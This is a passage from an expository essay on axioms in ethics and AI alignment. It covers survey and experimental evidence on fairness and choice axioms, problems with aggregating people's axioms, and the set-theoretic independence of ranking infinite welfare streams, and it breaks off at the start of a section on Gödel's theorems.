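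Nearly everyone accepts these two axioms, but they don't settle the choices on which ethical theories differ. They imply that welfare levels of 10 for Ann and 5 for Bob are better than 4 for Ann and 9 for Bob, because swapping the second pair gives 9 and 4, which is worse for both. But they can't rank (10, 4) against (7, 6). Utilitarians prefer the first because its total is higher, and people who give priority to the worst off prefer the second.

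### What 29 specialists agreed on

Philosophers show no sign of settling on one theory. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed the profession in 2020, roughly a third of respondents accepted or leaned towards each of the three main families of view, which focus on consequences, duties and character. (Respondents could choose more than one.)

In population ethics, 29 philosophers, economists and others published a joint statement, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021). They agreed that a theory may be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, and that the number of plausible principles implying it is no reason to doubt that ethics makes sense. They also agreed that a theory's other properties matter and may turn out to be decisive.

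The statement's signatories neither endorse nor oppose the Repugnant Conclusion or the total view, and they leave open whether avoiding the conclusion counts in a theory's favour. They also take no position on whether the idea of a life worth living is well defined, or on any population policy.

They reached their three points by different routes, and some of them reject arguments that others rely on:

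- The intuition against the conclusion may be unreliable, because people are bad at imagining huge numbers or at adding up many small benefits.
- The impossibility theorems may be good arguments for accepting it.
- The vast population may never be a real option, so a theory that implies the conclusion might never recommend anything repugnant in practice.
- If "worth living" has no meaning apart from a full ranking of populations, the conclusion may be ill-defined.
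- If what matters is how an outcome affects particular people, the large population may be no worse when its members would otherwise not exist.

The 29 signatories agreed to stop requiring theories to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, which removes an old axiom rather than adding a new one. This is progress of a sort, because more theories remain in contention, but it leaves fewer shared axioms. The statement also doesn't measure opinion in the field, since people who disagreed with it had no reason to sign. Its arguments had all appeared before, so it offers little new to someone who still finds the conclusion unacceptable.

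### Fruit, vitamins and fairness

Specialists may also be a poor sample of competent judges. Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021), in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, point out that the intuitions of a highly educated male professor with an income in the top tenth may be strongly biased. They suggest that people seeking reflective equilibrium should consider other people's judgements as well as their own.

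Few people outside universities have a view on prioritarianism, but many can judge a single case. *Empirical social choice* therefore recommends asking the public about separate axioms or solutions, which are simpler than the theories they belong to.

In *On Dividing Justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) asked people to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between Jones and Smith, who want the fruit only for an imaginary vitamin. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams from a grapefruit and none from an avocado. Smith's gets 50 milligrams from either. Giving Jones all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados gives the largest total, with 1,200 milligrams for Jones and 600 for Smith. Giving Jones 8 grapefruit and Smith everything else gives each of them 800 milligrams. Of 163 respondents, 82 per cent chose the division with equal amounts of the vitamin and 2 per cent chose the one with the largest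 total.

That result is weaker evidence against adding up benefits than it looks, because the answers changed when Yaari and Bar-Hillel gave 122 other people the same numbers as a matter of taste. In this version, Jones would pay up to a dollar a pound for grapefruit and detests avocados, while Smith would pay up to 50 cents a pound for either. Only 28 per cent chose the earlier favourite, and 35 per cent gave Jones all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados, which produces the highest total benefit.

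If only the numbers count, the two problems are identical, and every rule that Yaari and Bar-Hillel considered gives the same answer to both. A utilitarian can object that a dollar's worth of enjoyment and a milligram of a vitamin are not the same amount of welfare, so a rule based on welfare could treat the cases differently. Yaari and Bar-Hillel reply that real utilities mix needs with tastes, and that the two often can't be separated. They mention a sculptor who requires very expensive materials, which could be a need, a taste or something else. A reward model has a similar problem, because a record that somebody preferred one answer to another doesn't show whether the person needed the preferred answer or just liked it.

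Even when the question is about needs, people don't follow one rule in every case. When Smith got only 20 milligrams from each fruit, 82 per cent of respondents still equalised the vitamins, although this halved Jones's share. When Smith got 9.1 milligrams, equalising left Jones with 2 grapefruit, and support fell to 38 per cent. Most respondents evidently thought there was a limit to how much Jones should give up, but the rule of helping the worst off as much as possible sets no such limit.

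Other studies tested axioms more directly. Schokkaert and Tarroux report work by Yoram Amiel and Frank Cowell with 620 students in Germany, Sweden, Britain and Israel. One axiom was the transfer principle, which requires that moving income from a richer to a poorer person, without reversing their positions, makes society better off. Students compared two lists of incomes, (1, 4, 7, 10, 13) and (1, 5, 6, 10, 13). In the second list, the person with 7 has given one unit to the person with 4. When the question used numbers like these, 47 per cent of the answers agreed with the transfer principle, compared with 33 per cent when it was put in words. Depending on the format, 54 or 55 per cent agreed that a rise in one person's income makes society better off.

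Many of the students seem to have rejected the transfer because it leaves the poorest person further behind the second poorest, which they thought made the poorest worse off. Nearly all the students approved of a transfer from the richest person to the poorest. Similarly, most objections to raising one person's income came up when that person was already well off.

These results are about income, so they don't show that people reject the Pareto principle for welfare. A student who believes that falling behind is bad for the poor can accept the principle and still oppose a raise for the rich. However, Schokkaert and Tarroux note that an earlier study phrased in terms of utility also found limited support for the principle. They also find wide agreement that the cause of an income difference matters, with people more willing to compensate for bad luck than for lack of effort. An axiom based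 only on how much each person ends up with leaves out this distinction.

People's answers about an ethical axiom can depend heavily on how they are asked. In a survey of the Finnish population, Jukka Pirttilä and Roope Uusitalo measured how strongly people disliked inequality, on a scale where 0 means that only total income matters. When people were asked about taxing high earners to help low earners, with some of the money lost in the transfer, the median answer implied a score below 0.5. When they were asked to compare two possible outcomes of wage negotiations, the median was above 3. For the incomes in the tax questions, about €3,300 and €800 a month, a score of 0.5 means that a euro is worth roughly twice as much to society when it goes to the low earner, while a score of 3 means that it is worth about 70 times as much. Perhaps people distrust taxes more than they dislike inequality,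 but a developer who wanted to build the public's attitude to inequality into a machine would still have to choose between these numbers.

### Would people rather follow the axiom or their own choice?

Surveys like these record what people think before they have seen what an axiom implies. Economists studying the axioms of individual choice have also shown people that their own choices violate an axiom they accepted, then asked them what they want to change.

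In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) presented six axioms, including transitivity and Independence, to 110 people, mainly students at Ohio State University. Subjects could have each axiom applied as a rule that determined their choices. Under transitivity, someone who had picked lottery A over B and B over C would automatically get A rather than C. Subjects wanted the axiom applied about 85 per cent of the time. To check that people weren't just agreeing to anything, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that would give the person C rather than A. Subjects accepted these about 10 per cent of the time.

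The subjects then chose between lotteries that were likely to lead them to violate the axioms. Those who had accepted an axiom violated it about as often as those who had not. When Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them the conflicts, the subjects changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom in 47 per cent of cases and gave up the axiom in 13 per cent. In 37 per cent they left the conflict as it was.

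Newer studies weaken this evidence that reflection might bring people round to the axioms. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) analysed the same data one axiom at a time. For transitivity and for the rule that removing an unchosen option should not change one's choice, people reliably corrected their choices to fit the axiom more readily than to fit its opposite. This did not hold reliably for the other axioms, and there was no such difference for Independence. Bayle and colleagues then tested the rule about removing options on 451 people online. Of these, 78 per cent accepted the rule and 51 per cent accepted its opposite, so at least 29 per cent accepted both.

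Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) suspected that the absurd opposites had made the axioms look good by comparison. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, they left the opposites out and used lotteries that gave people a reason to break the axioms. In one problem, both lotteries offer a 20 per cent chance of €30, but the chance of €9 is 42 per cent in the first and 38 per cent in the second. The first has better odds, but a single random number decides both lotteries, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the first will pay nothing when the second would have paid €30. Someone who wants to avoid that regret may take the second.

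Of 237 subjects, 83 per cent accepted the axiom that people should choose the lottery that is better on paper, the highest rate for any axiom. The lowest was 40 per cent, for the axiom that Allais's puzzle tests, which says that changing a prize two lotteries share should not affect the choice between them. Nielsen and Rehbeck had found 82 per cent support for a very similar axiom. About 70 per cent of the violations that Herweg and colleagues could clearly classify were intentional, meaning that people kept choices that broke the axiom and had also declined to accept it.

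All three studies involve small sums of money, and the choices affect only the person making them. People might be more careful about moral axioms, or more stubborn. Still, if redesigning the experiment can halve acceptance of an axiom about lotteries, it would be unwise to adopt moral axioms on the basis of a single survey.

### A majority for every axiom and nobody for the theorem

Even if the surveys were reliable and showed a large majority for every axiom on a list, they would not show that anyone accepts what follows from the list.

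Each of the three premises of Harsanyi's theorem could have majority support even if nobody accepted all three. A third of the population might reject only the expected utility axioms for individuals, perhaps because of Allais's puzzle. Another third might reject only the expected utility axioms for the collective ranking, because it agrees with Diamond that this ranking should value fair lotteries. The last third might reject only Pareto indifference for gambles, because it cares about who ends up with what. Each premise would then have a two-thirds majority, and together the premises imply that collective utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. But nobody would be committed to that conclusion, because everyone would reject one of the premises.

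A vote on the axioms behind Arrhenius's simplest theorem could go even worse. People could be split into five equal groups, four of which each reject a different one of his conditions, while the fifth rejects transitivity. Each group's view would be consistent, and every axiom would win 80 per cent of the vote. But the five axioms together are contradictory, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a machine that reasoned from them could justify any action.

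Voting on complete lists of axioms would avoid the contradiction, but with several lists the voters could end up in a Condorcet cycle. Researchers could also tell people what the axioms imply before asking for their final answer, so that they can look for a reflective equilibrium as philosophers do. Schokkaert and Tarroux would like surveys to do this, but they warn that people without firm views may adopt the structure of whatever theory the researchers explain. Amiel and Cowell let students return to the numerical questions after reading the axiom in words, and only a small minority wanted to change their answers.

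We have no reason to expect everyone to revise their views in the same direction. Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion and others give up a premise that leads to it, and neither side has made a mistake in logic. More reflection could therefore make each person's views more consistent without reducing the disagreement between people.

### Agreeing on something other than the truth

People who can't agree on which axioms are true may still be able to agree on fair principles for AI. The philosopher Iason Gabriel has argued that the main task in aligning AI is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse on reflection, and that this does not require identifying the true moral principles. Gabriel considers three ways to find them: looking for values that many moral traditions already share, such as human rights; asking what principles people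 would choose without knowing their own position in society; and using voting or other methods from social choice theory.

Using shared values as axioms is attractive because people can accept the same value for different reasons. A Catholic and a utilitarian can both support a rule against torture without agreeing on why torture is wrong. But shared values tend to be vague, and Sidgwick's objection applies again once someone makes them precise. Many people support a right to life, for instance, but they disagree about whether it covers embryos.

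Choosing principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who one will be, doesn't produce a single answer either. Harsanyi assumed that the chooser had an equal chance of being each person and concluded that society should maximize the sum of utilities, while Rawls allowed the chooser no probabilities and concluded that the worst off should have priority. Choosing between these versions of the veil already means taking a side in the dispute the veil was meant to settle. Ordinary people's answers also depend on the set-up. Schokkaert and Tarroux conclude from the experiments that people prefer different distributions behind a veil of ignorance than when they act as a planner for others.

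Alternatively, people might be able to set aside their theories and agree on what to do. Arrhenius, Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears argue that theories that imply the Repugnant Conclusion may have the same implications as theories that avoid it for every choice people will actually face. Zuber and colleagues give this argument as one reason to worry less about the conclusion.

The total, average and critical-level views rank options the same way when a policy does not affect how many people there will be. They can also give the same ranking when the population size changes. All three rank 11 billion people at a welfare of 51 above 10 billion at 50. But if the larger population would be at 48, the total rises from 500 billion to 528 billion while the average falls, so the total and average views rank the options differently, and real policies could involve this trade-off.

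It is therefore worth checking case by case whether ethical theories agree on policy, because agreement could spare people a great deal of argument. But such agreement is less reliable for a machine that will face choices nobody has considered. Two theories that support the same energy policy for next year may imply opposite conclusions about how many people should live in the distant future. A developer who recorded only the shared verdict on energy would have given the machine no guidance on future population.

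### Letting everyone bring their own axioms

Abramowitz and Mattei (2025), in *Axiomatic Choice*, treat each participant's view of how to decide as an axiom, rather than searching for a common list. They describe a decision by the situation, the rule applied to it and the outcome. An axiom is anything that divides all possible decisions into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It can be about the situation (as when a vote requires a quorum), the rule, the outcome or some mixture. One of their examples is a researcher who wants a conference to choose its best paper by plurality vote, but would accept any rule if the researcher's own paper wins.

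Voters can't express a view like that in ordinary voting theory, because ballots record only which outcome they prefer. Abramowitz and Mattei think that human feedback used to train AI often has the same limitation. Someone who compares two answers can't easily say that the company should have used a different procedure. Abramowitz and Mattei take no position on which axioms are good, so their framework accommodates both selfish and principled views.

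They also find a problem with combining the axioms, which they call the Decision-Evaluation Paradox. Their example is abstract, but it can be restated in terms of loans. Ann accepts any rule that approves small loans, and has no view on large ones. Bob accepts only the rule that refuses small loans and approves large ones. A bank combines their axioms by a method from earlier work, going down an ordered list and using the first axiom that leaves only one possible outcome. Ann's axiom is first on the list. It settles small loans, so the bank approves them. It doesn't settle large ones, so the bank uses Bob's axiom and approves those too.

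The bank now approves every loan. It approves large loans because of Bob's axiom, but Bob objects to this rule because he would approve large loans only under a rule that refuses small ones. So a machine can base every decision on somebody's axiom and still follow a rule that violates that axiom. Abramowitz and Mattei prove that this can't happen when a single axiom settles every case and concerns only the rule, or only which outcome fits which situation. It can happen when a machine combines several people's axioms about rules, as a group with different values would want it to do.

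### Who writes the list?

The outcome in the loan example depends on who comes first. If Bob were at the top of the list, his axiom would settle both kinds of loan and Ann's would never count. So the bank needs a fair way to order the list, and people who disagree about loans may disagree about that too. They could vote on the order, but they would need a voting rule, and Arrow's theorem shows that with three or more options every such rule violates at least one condition that looks reasonable. Any method of handling disagreement about axioms seems to rest on further axioms.

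In practice the regress usually stops because people accept procedures without agreeing on the theory behind them. Citizens who have never heard of May's theorem accept the result of a majority vote, often because voting is familiar and they expect to win next time. These reasons can be enough for a parliament, but they are less reassuring for a new kind of machine, which has no such history and whose decisions may be harder to reverse at the next election.

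Whoever sets up the procedure also gains power over the result. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, has argued that there is no single set of "society's values" for an AI to find. Designers must first decide whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them, and they can't leave these decisions to the AI because it can't start until they are made. The experiments show how much the second decision alone can matter. A designer could build public support for maximising totals by describing the fruit as a matter of taste, or for equality by describing it as a matter of need.

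Participants can manipulate the result too. The bank's method ignores any axiom that leaves more than one outcome open. If Ann sincerely believes only that the bank should treat similar applicants alike, her axiom may never settle a case. She would have more influence if she pretended that her only axiom was a rule approving exactly the loans she wanted. Sidgwick found that moral principles lose support as they become more precise, but this method counts only those precise enough to settle a case.

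## Can an ethical question be undecidable from the axioms of set theory?

Anonymity and the Pareto principle have more support than almost any other ethical axioms, but they cause problems when there are infinitely many people. Economists encountered these problems when they asked how much a society should save for later generations if there is no last one. Frank Ramsey, in one of the first formal studies of the question in 1928, called it "ethically indefensible" to give people's enjoyments less weight because they come later. Whether a complete ranking can treat all generations equally depends on the Axiom of Choice.

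### Infinite streams of welfare

Write a possible future as an endless list of numbers, one for the welfare of each generation. In the stream (1, 0, 0, …), the first generation has a welfare of 1 and all the others have 0. An ethical ranking, as Zame calls it, puts all such streams in order and meets four conditions:

- It is complete.
- It is transitive.
- If no generation is worse off in one stream than in another, and at least one is better off, the first stream is better (the strong Pareto principle).
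- Swapping the welfare of two generations makes no difference, and neither does any finite number of swaps (finite anonymity).

With finitely many generations, adding up their welfare would satisfy all four. With infinitely many, the totals are often infinite and no longer distinguish between streams.

Some comparisons are still easy. The stream (1, 0, 0, …) ties with (0, 1, 0, …), because one swap turns the first into the second, and both are worse than (1, 1, 0, 0, …). But now compare (1, 0, 1, 0, …), called Odd, with (0, 1, 0, 1, …), called Even. A finite number of swaps leaves all sufficiently late generations unchanged, and among those, Odd is better for every odd-numbered generation and Even for every even-numbered one. So no finite number of swaps can make either stream at least as good as the other for every generation. The four conditions allow Odd to be better, Even to be better,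 or the two to tie, so the comparison is logically independent of them, as the parallel postulate is of Euclid's other axioms.

A tie looks like the fair answer, but it has a price. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, shows that it conflicts with stationarity, the requirement that if two streams give the first generation the same welfare, deleting that generation doesn't change how they compare. A slight extension of the argument shows that Odd has to win:

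1. Suppose Even is at least as good as Odd. Swapping the first two generations of Odd gives (0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …), which ties with Odd, so Even is at least as good as this stream too.
2. Both streams now start with 0. Deleting that generation turns Even into Odd, and turns the other stream into (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …). So Odd is at least as good as (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …).
3. That stream is the same as Even except that the first generation has 1 instead of 0, so it is better than Even. Odd is therefore better than Even, which contradicts the supposition.

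Stationarity sounds harmless, yet it brings back a preference for having the good generations first.

### A ranking that exists but has no formula

In 1965 the economist Peter Diamond proved that no ethical ranking is continuous. Continuity implies that if streams that all tie with *x* converge to *y* uniformly across generations, then *y* also ties with *x*.

To see the conflict, let *x* and *y* differ only in the first generation, which has welfare 1 in *x* and 0 in *y*, and let every fraction from 0 to 1 occur somewhere among the later generations. Pick later generations at 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0. In *x*, move the 1 to the generation at 0.9, the 0.9 to the one at 0.8, and so on, until the generation at 0 has 0.1 and the first generation has 0. This takes finitely many swaps, so the new stream ties with *x*. Every generation's welfare in the new stream is also within 0.1 of its welfare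 in *y*. Smaller steps bring the new stream as close to *y* as we like, so continuity would make *x* and *y* tie, although *x* is better by the Pareto principle.

Many researchers don't find this decisive, because continuity is a technical condition that depends on how one measures the distance between streams. Lauwers points out that under one such measure every ranking is continuous.

In 1980 Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved that ethical rankings exist. He began with an incomplete ranking that places one stream above another only if finitely many swaps make it at least as good for every generation and better for some. Edward Szpilrajn's 1930 lemma implies that this ranking can be completed without breaking transitivity. The lemma depends on the Axiom of Choice, since no rule settles the infinitely many undecided pairs. Hermann Weyl compared proofs of this kind to learning that a treasure exists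 without learning where it is.

In 2003, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra made a ranking of the streams look less useful by proving that no function can give every stream a number so that better streams get higher numbers, even if the only welfare levels are 0 and 1. One can see why by listing all the fractions between 0 and 1 and assigning one to each generation. For each real number *r* between 0 and 1, let *S*(*r*) be the stream in which the generations with fractions below *r* have 1 and the rest have 0. Let *S*⁺(*r*) be the same stream with one more generation at 1, which makes it better. If *s* is greater than *r*, then *S*(*s*) is better than *S*⁺(*r*), because infinitely many more generations have 1 (comparing the two may require a swap to line up the extra generation). A scoring function would therefore assign each real number its own interval, from the score of *S*(*r*) to the score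 of *S*⁺(*r*), with no overlaps. Each interval contains a fraction, so there would be at least as many fractions as real numbers, which Georg Cantor proved false.

In *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders*, Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2020) extend this argument to a weaker Pareto principle that ignores gains to a vanishing share of the generations. A reward model is a scoring function, so it could not represent an ethical ranking of infinite futures.

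### Tossing coins for the generations

Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel conjectured in 2003 that nobody could describe such a ranking explicitly. Zame and Lauwers confirmed it by different routes.

Zame's proof is about probability. In its simplest version, every generation has a welfare of 0 or 1:

1. Make two streams, *x* and *y*, by tossing a fair coin for each generation. Suppose the ranking is measurable, which means that the event "*x* is better than *y*" has a definite probability.
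2. Finite swaps never affect this event. A theorem known as the Hewitt–Savage zero–one law then implies that its probability is 0 or 1. The event "*y* is better than *x*" has the same probability by symmetry. They can't both be certain, so both have probability 0, and two random streams almost surely tie.
3. There must then be some fixed stream *z* that ties with almost every stream. Take a random stream and turn over the coin for the first generation. The result is just as random, so it almost surely ties with *z* too. But changing one generation from 0 to 1 or back makes a stream better or worse, so the old and the new stream can't both tie with *z*.

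So the ranking isn't measurable. The set of pairs in which the first stream is better can't be assigned a probability, just as some pieces of the Banach–Tarski ball can't be assigned a volume. Zame proves the same when welfare can be any number from 0 to 1. In that case, it is enough to assume a much weaker Pareto principle that applies only if every generation gains.

Most of calculus and economics needs only Dependent Choice, a weaker form of the Axiom of Choice that allows an endless series of choices, each of which may depend on the ones before. In 1970 Robert Solovay constructed a model of Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF) with Dependent Choice in which every set of real numbers is measurable. Zame shows that an ethical ranking would give rise to a non-measurable set of real numbers, so Solovay's model contains no ethical ranking. By Svensson's theorem, any model of ZF in which the full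 Axiom of Choice holds does contain one. The existence of an ethical ranking is therefore logically independent of ZF with Dependent Choice.

Solovay had to assume that ZFC has a model containing a very large infinite set, a "strongly inaccessible cardinal" (Mathias, 2020, *Flutters and Chameleons*). Later work removes the need for this assumption for ethical rankings that satisfy the strong Pareto principle. *Social welfare relations and irregular sets* (Dubey and Laguzzi, 2020) proves that such a ranking also produces a set without the Baire property, another standard of regularity for sets of real numbers. There are models of ZF with Dependent Choice in which every set of real numbers has that property, and their existence requires only that ZF is consistent, according to *On Strongly Equitable Social Welfare Orders Without the Axiom of Choice* (2024).

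### Ramsey against Ramsey

Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reaches a similar result without probability. Frank Ramsey proved that if someone colours every pair of whole numbers red or blue, there is an infinite set of numbers whose pairs all have the same colour. This can fail if one colours infinite sets of numbers instead of pairs. A colouring is non-Ramsey if every infinite set contains infinite subsets of both colours, and proving that such colourings exist takes more than ZF with Dependent Choice.

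Lauwers uses an ethical ranking to colour every infinite set of whole numbers red or blue so that each one has infinite subsets of both colours. The numbers in a set are treated as dates at which good times start and stop. The first stream has 1 from the first date up to the second, from the third up to the fourth, and so on. The second stream has 1 in the periods between. The set is red if the second stream is better, and blue otherwise. Deleting the first date from a red set swaps the two streams, except that one of them loses a finite stretch of good times, so the smaller set is blue. With more care, one can also turn any blue set red by deleting dates.

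This proof needs the Pareto principle only for cases where infinitely many generations gain, which is a weaker assumption than Zame's when there are two welfare levels. Solovay's model also has no non-Ramsey colourings. Dubey and Laguzzi add that, with two levels, an ethical ranking requires strictly more of the Axiom of Choice than non-measurable sets or non-Ramsey colourings do.

### Infinitely many voters

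In 1970 Peter Fishburn proved that with infinitely many voters, some voting rules satisfy all of Arrow's conditions. Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann then explained why, as Eastaugh (2023) recounts in *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics*.

A coalition is decisive if the group prefers one option to another whenever all the coalition's members do. Under any rule that satisfies the Pareto principle and independence of irrelevant alternatives, the decisive coalitions form what mathematicians call an ultrafilter. This means that the set of all voters is decisive, any coalition that contains a decisive one is decisive, the voters shared by two decisive coalitions are themselves decisive, and whenever the voters are divided into two groups, exactly one of the groups is decisive.

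Eight voters must therefore have a dictator. If they are divided into two groups of four, one group is decisive. If that group is divided into pairs, one pair is decisive, and so is one of its two members. With infinitely many voters, repeated division need not lead to a single decisive voter. An ultrafilter in which no single voter is decisive is called free. If the voters are numbered, a free ultrafilter makes either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered voters decisive, and it likewise makes one side decisive in every other division into two groups.

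ZF can't prove that free ultrafilters exist, and Eastaugh notes that, given ZF, Fishburn's theorem is equivalent to the statement that every infinite set has one. The theorem no longer needs Choice if one considers only countably many coalitions and patterns of preference. Eastaugh proves that it then needs no stronger axioms than some standard theorems of calculus do. But this doesn't make the rules usable, because H. Reiju Mihara had shown for one such society that any computable rule without a dictator could be used to solve the halting problem. No computer can solve that problem, which is to tell whether a given program ever stops.

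Free ultrafilters also produce ethical rankings. Lauwers explains how to construct one by comparing the total welfare of the first *n* generations in two streams at each horizon *n*. One stream is at least as good as another if the horizons at which its total is at least as high form a decisive coalition. Odd is ahead of Even by 1 at every odd horizon, and they are level at every even horizon. So Odd is better if the odd horizons are decisive, and the two tie if the even horizons are. We can get a ranking that puts Even ahead by using an ultrafilter in which the odd horizons are decisive and swapping generations 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on in every stream before comparing.

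### What is undecidable here?

These results leave open whether a certain mathematical object exists, but not whether any act is right. A government deciding whether to build a sea wall has no reason to consider models of set theory. Mathematicians who accept ZFC can also regard the question of existence as settled, because ZFC proves that ethical rankings exist.

Given Solovay's assumption, even ZFC can neither prove nor disprove that a definable ethical ranking exists. Zame proves that no formula can be proved in ZFC to define an ethical ranking. The proof uses a model of Solovay's in which the Axiom of Choice holds but every definable set of real numbers is measurable. A definable ethical ranking does exist under the axiom of constructibility, which Gödel came to reject, because that axiom provides a definable order in which to settle the undecided pairs one by one.

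Someone who believes that every two infinite futures are comparable, and that "better than" obeys the other three conditions, must also accept that non-measurable sets exist, which is a strange consequence for a view about fairness between generations. A believer in the Axiom of Choice can accept it, but the axiom then implies that there are a huge number of ethical rankings that order Odd and Even differently, and it is no reason to think that any one of them is correct. It seems more plausible that some of these comparisons are gaps.

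Even if someone chose an ethical ranking, a machine couldn't apply it to arbitrary streams. It could never read enough generations of two streams to decide which is better, because all the later generations could have 1 in the first stream and 0 in the second, which would make the first better, or the reverse. A machine could do more with streams that follow a known pattern, but somebody would have to supply a rule for using the pattern.

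### Ways out and their costs

The overtaking criterion, which Carl Christian von Weizsäcker and Hiroshi Atsumi proposed in 1965, is incomplete. It ranks one stream above another if, from some generation on, the first stream's running total stays ahead by at least some fixed amount. In Lauwers's example, (0.2, 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, …) is better than (0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0, …) because its total is always ahead by 0.2 or 0.1. The criterion leaves Odd and Even unranked because Odd's total does not stay ahead of Even's.

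Zame shows that gaps like this are normal. Under any measurable ranking that treats generations equally, two random streams are almost surely unranked or tied. When overtaking is used to rank the tosses of two identical coins, this happens because the lead keeps switching between them. But if one coin comes up 1 slightly more often than the other, its running total will almost surely take a permanent lead. The result is less damaging than it sounds, because a policy that permanently improves people's lives is more like this second case.

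Overtaking also depends on the order of the generations. If we count two odd-numbered generations for every even-numbered one, Odd stays ahead of Even, and if we do the opposite, Even stays ahead. Generations have a natural order in time, but infinitely many people spread out in space have none. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) therefore requires that reordering both streams in the same way never changes the result. It identifies a utilitarian ranking as the largest one that satisfies this requirement, the strong Pareto principle and one further axiom. Any such ranking must leave Odd and Even tied or unranked. Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007) prove in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* that overtaking has no scoring function either.

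Kenneth Arrow objected on moral grounds to treating all generations alike. If the first generation can make an investment that benefits every later generation, even slightly, the total gain is infinite, so equal treatment would require the first generation to give up nearly everything. Arrow found it unacceptable to demand that much saving from anyone.

Discounting avoids this by giving up anonymity, since later generations count for less. Tjalling Koopmans derived this rule from five axioms, including continuity and stationarity, and it yields a complete ranking with a scoring function that a machine can calculate as precisely as it likes from a finite part of the stream. The axioms don't determine the discount factor, however, and small differences matter enormously. Lauwers reproduces figures by Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber for the smallest return that would justify investing one dollar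 today:

| Years until the return | Discount rate of 1.4 per cent | Discount rate of 2.7 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $2.00 | $3.79 |
| 100 | $4.02 | $14.36 |
| 200 | $16.13 | $206.11 |
| 1,000 | $1.09 million | $372 billion |

Lauwers also describes a forest that could give every generation a welfare of 0.25 for ever. Alternatively, *n* generations could live at 0.1 while the forest grows and the next *n* at 1 while they cut it down, leaving everyone afterwards with 0. A planner who discounts future welfare will choose to destroy the forest. At a discount rate of 1.4 per cent per period, the best plan is to wait for about 57 periods and use up the forest over the next 57. A lower rate only delays the destruction. Under the overtaking criterion, preserving the forest is better, because its total welfare passes the other plan's after about 250 periods and keeps growing.

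Zame notes that the same theorems apply to a single agent that lives forever and doesn't care when its rewards arrive. Designers of reinforcement learning systems usually include a discount factor, which avoids the problem but makes the agent somewhat impatient.

One can also weaken the Pareto principle. In *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) apply it only when nobody loses and all but finitely many generations gain. They prove that an anonymous scoring function then exists exactly when the possible welfare levels contain no endless chain with neither a lowest nor a highest member. If the levels are 1, 2, 3 and so on, they give an explicit rule. The stream with fewer generations at level 1 ranks higher. If the streams tie there, the comparison moves to level 2, and so on until it reaches a level with infinitely many generations.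 The drawback is that all streams with infinitely many generations at the lowest level tie. For example, a future in which 99 of every 100 generations are at level 2 and the other is at level 1 ranks no higher than one with the proportions reversed. If welfare can be any number between 0 and 1, the levels do contain such a chain, and every complete ranking that meets the conditions is again non-constructive.

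The simplest way to avoid this problem is to add up everyone's welfare until a fixed date. This satisfies all four conditions for the people it includes, but it ignores everyone later, and the choice of date can decide the result. For example, cutting down the forest looks best if the date falls just after the forest disappears.

A planner who is sure that humanity will end, but not when, can weight each generation's welfare by the chance that the generation will exist. If the risk of extinction is the same every year, the result is a discounted sum in which nobody counts for less merely because of when they live. But this reasoning justifies a discount rate only as high as the annual risk. A rate of 1.4 per cent would imply that humanity has about one chance in four of surviving the next century.

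## Do Gödel's theorems limit what a moral system can settle?

A planner who is sure that humanity will end can leave out infinite streams of welfare, along with the rankings of them that depend on the Axiom of Choice. Arithmetic is harder to leave out, because a moral theory that counts people or adds up benefits seems to need it. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent set of axioms that a computer program could list settles every question of arithmetic. Some philosophers and lawyers have argued that ethics and law have the same limit, or that the limit applies to machines but not people.

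### What Gödel proved

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem has three conditions:

- The axioms are consistent.
- A computer could list them. The list may be endless, as long as some program produces it.
- They are strong enough for a modest amount of arithmetic, including both addition and multiplication of whole numbers.

Any axioms that meet these conditions leave some statement in their own language neither provable nor refutable. The second theorem, which needs slightly more arithmetic, adds that such axioms cannot prove their own consistency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, seven simple axioms about whole numbers are enough for the first theorem, and both theorems apply to ZFC and stronger systems.

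All three conditions are necessary. Contradictory axioms prove every statement, so they leave none undecided. Taking every true statement of arithmetic as an axiom would give a complete and consistent theory, but no program could list those axioms.

Gödel's proof gives every formula and every proof a code number, much as a computer stores text. Checking a proof then becomes a calculation, and "this formula has a proof" becomes a statement about whole numbers. Gödel constructed a statement G that the axioms prove equivalent to "no number codes a proof of G". If the axioms prove G, then some number codes that proof. The axioms can prove this by calculation, so they also refute G and are inconsistent. Now suppose the axioms are consistent but refute G. Then no number codes a proof of G, and the axioms can prove this for each number separately, but they also prove that some number does code one.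 Gödel needed an extra assumption to exclude this second case, and in 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a variant of G for which consistency is enough. For the second theorem, Gödel noted that the axioms can prove "if these axioms are consistent, then G". If consistent axioms also proved their own consistency, they would prove G, which the first theorem rules out.

G is undecided only relative to a particular list of axioms. Adding G to the list makes it provable, but the longer list then has its own undecided statement. Gödel pointed this out in a 1931 footnote, as the logician Rachael Alvir told Wolchover.

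### From arithmetic to ethics and law

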